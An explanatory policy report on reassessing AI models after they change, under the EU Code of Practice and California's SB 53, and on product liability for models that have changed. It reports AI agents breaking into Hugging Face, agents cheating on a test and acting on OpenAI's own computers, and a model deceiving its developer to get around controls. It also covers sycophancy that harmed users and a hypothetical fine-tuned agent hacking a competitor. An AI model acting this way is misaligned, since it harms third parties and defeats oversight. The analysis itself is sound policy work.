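- The model's capabilities, propensities or *affordances* (what its setting allows it to do) have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
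- A serious incident or near miss has occurred that involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier assessment, or testing methods have materially improved.

A developer may therefore have to reassess a model that nobody has altered. If researchers discovered how to get much better answers about pathogens from a model released in January, its old test results would understate what it could do. And if one model hacked a company, the developer might have to update its reports on similar models too.

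These rules cover many more changes than a compute threshold could, but they are vaguer. The developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. The rules also apply only to systemic risks, so an update that made a chatbot flatter its users, as GPT-4o's did in April 2025, would require a new report only if the developer had treated flattery as part of such a risk.

If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change. In other cases, such as an incident, it must finish them within a reasonable time after learning of the problem. It doesn't have to repeat any part of its earlier assessment that still applies. It may deliver the report to the EU's AI Office up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith.

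Many small changes could add up to a large one even if none of them is material. To limit this, the Code requires an updated report at least every six months for any model among the developer's most capable on the market. A developer that released new weights every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, could still go through about 875 versions between reports. Signatories also have to run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or access to new tools.

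### Similarly safe or safer

A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. It can also skip the update if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer also has to know enough about how it works and what it can do. To count as similarly safe, the other model must meet three conditions:

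- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

For example, if the reference model scores 40% on a virology benchmark, a model that scores 39% meets the second condition, and one that scores 55% almost certainly doesn't. But the comparison depends on the quality of the benchmark. If both models score 98%, the test may be too easy to show which of them could help more with a weapon. Under the Code, developers should leave a safety margin for such uncertainty.

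The exception in Measure 7.6 removes only the six-monthly deadline. If a change materially undermines the developer's explanation, the developer still has to update the report. The exception is therefore narrower than it sounds, although *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes it as broad.

Under the Commission's definition, the old and new versions might be the same model, so this comparison needs a narrower one. The Code therefore uses "model" to mean a single version in comparisons, but in risk assessments the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would probably count as two versions of one model, so an assessment that covered only Fable would be incomplete.

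### California lets developers draw the line

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The model with 400 billion weights is at about half the threshold. If its developer trained it on another 21 trillion tokens, the total would reach 1.008 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model would become a frontier model.

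The law seems not to cover a hospital that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The wording isn't perfectly clear, since the computing total for a modified model includes the original training run.

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. For smaller developers, the report can be short, with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A *large* frontier developer, which with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. A system card can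 serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to publish a new report.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, offers a reasonable argument for this. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. The law lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

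But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is an especially serious problem for modified models, because outsiders often can't tell that a model has changed. A developer could set a sensible threshold and then fail to report an update that crossed it.

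California regulators also cannot change which models SB 53 covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Proposed amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

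The same change can be treated quite differently under the European and Californian rules. The table covers a model that is large enough for both sets of rules to apply and whose developer has signed the Code.

| Change | EU guidelines and Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital fine-tunes a downloaded model on 10 million tokens | The hospital does not become a provider | Probably no report from the hospital |
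| The developer trains a released model further, and it becomes much better at hacking | The same model, but a full assessment before the new version's release | A new report if the developer's framework counts this as a substantial modification |
| The developer lets the same weights reason for much longer | The same model, with a full assessment first if the change is material | The same test under the developer's framework |
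| Researchers find a better way to draw out a released model's dangerous abilities | An updated report within a reasonable time if the old explanation no longer holds | No new transparency report, because nobody has deployed a new version |

### Numbers and judgement in company frameworks

SB 53 leaves so much to companies' frameworks that the precision of their triggers matters. Early frameworks used numerical triggers. In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If each release raised effective compute by 50%, OpenAI's compute trigger would call for new tests at the second release, Anthropic's old policy at the fourth, and Google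 DeepMind's compute trigger at the fifth.

OpenAI relied more on judgement when it revised its framework in April 2025. The new version covered any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addressed the risks. Its examples included publishing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large capability gains.

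Publishing the weights is a good example of a change that a compute trigger would miss, because the model stays the same but its safeguards no longer protect it. The example of unexpected gains is less helpful, since a developer has to test an update before it can know the gains were large. A quick automatic test of every update could solve this problem, with a full assessment only if scores rose by more than a set amount.

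Developers also have to decide when to test a model during development. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company strengthened its monitoring of models in training and evaluation. It also introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for its model Astra before wider use inside the company. Testing at that point can protect employees and outsiders from a model that the company may never release.

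### Incidents before release

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, and making a model available to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. But large developers must also address internal use in their frameworks and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use.

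They must also report critical safety incidents, but most types of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to another California Assembly analysis. One category, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether agents that cheat on a test and hack a company meet that description. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

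On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not what five of the agents did on OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, partly to stop models from getting around internal controls.

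The European Code's incident rules already look wider. They apply throughout a model's lifecycle, from pretraining onward, and call for developers to submit an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes an objection from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems. Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary, but argues that monitoring would cost smaller developers more than they could easily afford and so protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often couldn't. The objection would be strong if the new duties applied to every developer, but if they applied only above SB 53's existing revenue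 threshold of $500 million, a start-up would be exempt until it was fairly large.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers could still act on it. The company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

### Other states and Congress

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, and The Next Web reports that the versions passed there have stronger requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. These measures mainly concern a company's procedures. If other states also let developers decide which modifications are substantial, a company's own definition could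 determine what it has to report across much of the country.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also base developers' duties on their size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version introduced in July, which combines company-wide duties, such as risk-management frameworks and independent audits, with model cards for individual models. The bill includes ongoing assessments, so an assessment at release alone would not be enough.

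Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two other proposals that would go further. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. For a product that changes every few days, the rule's effect would depend on whether an update counts as a release. If it did, approval could take longer than the version stayed in use. If it didn't, a developer could get a modest model approved and improve it afterwards.

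The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators with continuous access could examine changes between releases. A limit on growth would apply to the difference between versions, so officials would need to test each version the same way and agree on how large an increase to allow. None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December 2026.

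## Who is liable when the harmful version is not the tested one?

Rules about new assessments are meant to prevent harm. Once someone has been hurt, a court has to decide who pays, perhaps months after the developer published its tests and after several changes to the model. The injured person can usually argue that a product was defective, that somebody was careless, or both.

### Defects and carelessness

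*Product liability* depends on whether a product was defective. The injured person has to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused them harm. Under *strict liability*, they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a toaster's faulty wiring starts a fire, the manufacturer pays even if its inspections were excellent.

*Negligence* depends on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. In an American case from 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

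*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of that harm. For example, if a €20,000 test would remove a 1% risk of €5 million in harm, the expected harm is €50,000, and skipping the test is careless. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but they do ask what a company could have foreseen and what it would have cost to prevent.

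A product liability claim needs an identifiable product, because someone has to show what was defective. A negligence claim concerns conduct, which can extend over many versions. A company that never tests its updates may be careless whichever update caused the harm, but the injured person still has to show that testing would probably have prevented it.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products.

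Software is a product under Article 4. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that this includes software that runs as a cloud service. Free software counts too, but Article 2 excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion probably covers a hobbyist who uploads a merged model, but not a company that publishes weights to attract customers.

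Only people, not companies, can claim compensation. Article 6 covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and data used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. An assistant whose memory gradually weakens its refusals can be defective even if it was safe when it was sold.

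A manufacturer's control over its product largely determines whether it can use a pre-release test as a defence. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, or if it makes or consents to changes. A developer that hosts its own model clearly has this control. Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A developer whose February update caused an injury therefore can't avoid liability by showing that the model was safe in January.

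A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer still controls the product, knowledge gained after release counts too. If researchers publish a better test in April, an AI developer will find it harder to argue in June that the defect was undiscoverable.

Article 8 covers people who change somebody else's product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

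- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

These conditions don't involve computing power, so a company could become a manufacturer by turning a downloaded general model into a dosing tool, even if its fine-tuning fell far below the Commission's one-third compute threshold for downstream modifiers.

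Someone who modifies a product is not liable if they prove that the defect relates to a part the modification didn't affect. This is easier to show for a car with new brakes than for a neural network, because fine-tuning a network on insecure code can change its answers about unrelated subjects.

### When a changing product goes on sale

The directive doesn't specify whether a new snapshot behind an old alias is a new product. The answer could determine which law applies to a model launched before December 2026. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules.

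The same uncertainty affects how long people have to claim. They have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation also generally expires ten years after the product went on sale, though the ten years start again after a substantial modification (Articles 16 and 17). If an assistant goes on sale in 2027 and receives only small updates, a user it injures in 2038 could be too late to claim, even if the developer updated it the week before. The developer and the user would therefore have reason to dispute whether any of the updates was substantial.

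### National laws

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria's parliament still had no government bill before it on 4 December.

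In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive allows few national differences, but some matter for AI. Finland will continue to exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will keep the defence and its existing exception for genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden have drafted wording that may help injured people when technical complexity makes a defect hard to prove. Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits that wording.

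Negligence remains a matter of national law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposal for separate AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back.

### Three American cases

Plaintiffs in the United States have described the source of the harm in different ways. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiff named the Character.AI app. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the app manipulated him with characters that presented themselves as real people. The company argued that strict product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

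In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's design-defect claim proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. At that stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not rule that the app was defective. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component.

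Garcia's lawyers, by contrast, said in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the core issue was whether the language model behind the chatbots was defective. The difference affects what evidence is relevant. A missing age check could be a defect in the app even if the model were flawless, whereas a claim about the model would lead lawyers to examine its training.

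The case did not produce an answer, because Google and Character.AI agreed to settle it in January 2026. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST) reports that the court dismissed the case, allowing 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits.

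In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the alleged defect is in GPT-4o and its design. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They allege that GPT-4o's memory, humanlike empathy and sycophancy encouraged psychological dependence, and that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. They claim both defective design and negligence. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least partly to misuse of ChatGPT. No court had ruled by then on whether GPT-4o was defective.

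OpenAI used the name "GPT-4o" for several successive versions, so dates matter here. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update that it later withdrew. OpenAI's explanation of that update therefore doesn't describe the version he used. The explanation could still be relevant to the negligence claim, because OpenAI said none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.

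California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Because the state's theory concerns the company's safeguards, it depends much less on which snapshot the agents were running than a claim about a defective model would.

### A worked case

An invented case shows how the European rules might apply. In January 2027, a developer tests a model and finds that it recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller in 0.1% of relevant answers. In March, another company uses the developer's service to fine-tune the model on friendly conversations with patients, then sells it as a health app under its own name. In May, a user, Maria, complains about warnings, and the app stores a note that she wants short answers without them. In June, she asks how much of the painkiller she and her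 father can take. The app recommends too much, and both suffer liver damage.

Experts then test the question with and without each change.

| Model | Dangerous answers with no memory | Dangerous answers with Maria's memory |
|---|---|---|
| January snapshot | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.5% | 6% |

The risk would have been about 92% lower without the note in memory and about 97% lower without fine-tuning. Each change was therefore probably necessary for the harm. The two percentages add up to far more than 100%, so they can't be used to divide the blame.

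| Claim | What the claimant has to prove | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Maria or her father against the app company, for a defective product | The app was defective and the defect caused the injury | Nobody could have discovered the defect by June |
| Maria or her father against the developer, for a defective component | The model was defective, and it made the app defective and so caused the injury | The defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions |
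| Maria or her father against either company, for negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, for example by not testing the model with stored memories, and this caused the injury | The company did all the testing that was reasonable |
| Maria's father against Maria, for negligence | It was unreasonable of her to give him that dose | A reasonable person would have trusted the app |
| The app company against the developer, after paying compensation | The developer is also liable, or broke their contract | The contract makes the app company bear the cost |

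The claim against the app company is the simplest. The company sold the app under its own name, so it is the manufacturer. It also controlled the memory system, so it can't argue that the defect arose only in May.

The claim against the developer depends on whether the component was the January snapshot or the fine-tuned model, because the developer's good test results describe only the snapshot. The case for the fine-tuned model seems stronger, since the developer ran the training, stored the new weights and supplied the answers. But Article 11 protects a component manufacturer if the defect is attributable to instructions from the maker of the finished product. The directive doesn't specify whether training data counts as instructions, so the developer could reasonably argue that it does.

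The developer would have a stronger defence if the app company had downloaded published weights and fine-tuned them itself. The change would probably have been outside the developer's control, and the developer could show that the defect arose later. The injured pair might reply that a licence permitting changes amounts to consent, and therefore to control.

If both companies are liable, Maria's father can recover full compensation from either one (Article 12). Maria giving him the painkiller doesn't reduce his claim, but if she was at fault, that could reduce her own (Article 13). Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude its liability to Maria or her father (Article 15).

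### Which records matter

The experts could run their comparison only because somebody had kept several records:

- the exact January snapshot and its test results
- the fine-tuning data and settings, the resulting snapshot, and any checks on it
- the system prompt, filters and other settings in use on the day in June
- Maria's stored memories at that moment, and which of them the system gave to the model
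- her question and the app's answer

Outsiders usually can't reconstruct this history from what developers publish. Under Article 9, once Maria has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence they hold. If a company doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective (Article 10). The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and Maria shows that it is likely. The companies may rebut these presumptions.

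Article 9 covers only evidence at a company's disposal. A company that never saved the memories may have nothing to hand over, and Maria would probably have to rely on the presumption about technical difficulty. That would help her, but less than a clear duty to keep version records. Such a duty would also affect privacy, since the most useful record in this case is a copy of the information the app held about her.

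### Duties upstream, downstream or both

The developer can fix a flaw for all its customers at once and has the best access to the model's weights and training. The app company knows who its users are, what they will ask and which mistakes could injure them. If a law makes only one of them responsible, the other may do less to prevent harm.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, later published in the journal PNAS, study this problem with game theory. In the simplest version, a general developer raises a model's safety to *β*₀. A specialist company then adapts the model and raises its safety to *β*₁. Safer products earn more revenue, which the companies share. Their profits are

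developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²,

where *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, *δ* is the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how quickly costs rise. Each company chooses whatever earns it the most, and the specialist leaves the market if it would make a loss. The table shows what the formulas give if *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies share revenue equally.

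| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| Developer must reach 0.3 and specialist 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

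Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. A rule that makes the specialist bring the product to 0.4 lowers its safety by a fifth, even though the product already exceeds that level. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the specialist has to do all the work, so the developer contributes nothing and earns slightly more. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak rule has this effect whenever the two companies share revenue.

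A stronger rule for the specialist raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules for both companies produce the same level of safety and make both better off than without regulation. Each company wanted the other to contribute more, but neither could trust the other to do so without a rule.

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, by Laufer, cautions that the model doesn't assess any existing law or show whether liability works better than audits or taxes. The model also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. In the worked case, the app company might be unable to fix a flaw in weights it can't inspect, however much it spent. The argument for upstream duties is therefore stronger than the model suggests.

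The directive seems to place duties on both companies, because an injured person can sue either. But a large developer could use its contract to make the app company reimburse it for any compensation it pays. Article 12 restricts claims between the two only where the supplier of the software component was a small business and the other company agreed to waive them. A developer with most of the bargaining power could therefore end up with much the same incentives as if only the app company were liable.

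Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies as entities, has suggested shielding some developers from liability for their customers' misuse. To qualify, a developer would have to meet the standards of a government-licensed private body. It would still be liable if a model escaped during testing and harmed outsiders. The plan would give developers more certainty, but a victim of misuse could go uncompensated if the person responsible had no money. The plan would also work only if the private bodies set demanding standards.

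### Agents that act on their own

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects to treating advanced AI as a product. Product law traditionally assumes that a manufacturer makes a tool for a purpose and a person uses it. An autonomous agent may work for many people at once, or follow instructions so vague that nobody clearly directed what it did. Leicht adds, drawing on Ball, that strict liability encourages safer development only if developers can reduce the risks. If they can't predict what an agent will do, they may not release it, and a court that orders compensation for one injury won't credit them for the people the agent helped.

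This objection is persuasive for some agents, but it doesn't rule out product liability. A developer can often reduce a risk without predicting each action, for instance by denying an agent access to payments. Strict liability applies even if no one intended the action, and the European directive explicitly accounts for continued learning. In the worked case, Maria's vague request for short answers would not make it hard to identify the manufacturer.

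Leicht's point about systems that companies use internally is stronger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so there may have been no product on the market to call defective. Hugging Face also couldn't claim under the directive because it is a company. Leicht would rather regulate developers and the inputs to AI, which fits this incident better.

The SAFE AI Act draft contains a liability rule that might apply when the harmful version is not the tested one. According to Transformer, the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An attack like the one on Hugging Face is an obvious example. If the final text required no proof of a defect or carelessness, the victim would mainly have to show that the developer's model carried out the attack and that nobody intended it.

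The rule would be harder to apply after a customer changed the model. A fine-tuned agent might break into a competitor's network because its training rewarded persistence, even if the customer never intended a break-in. Congress would need to decide whether the agent was still the original developer's model, whether the customer had become a developer too, and whose intentions counted.
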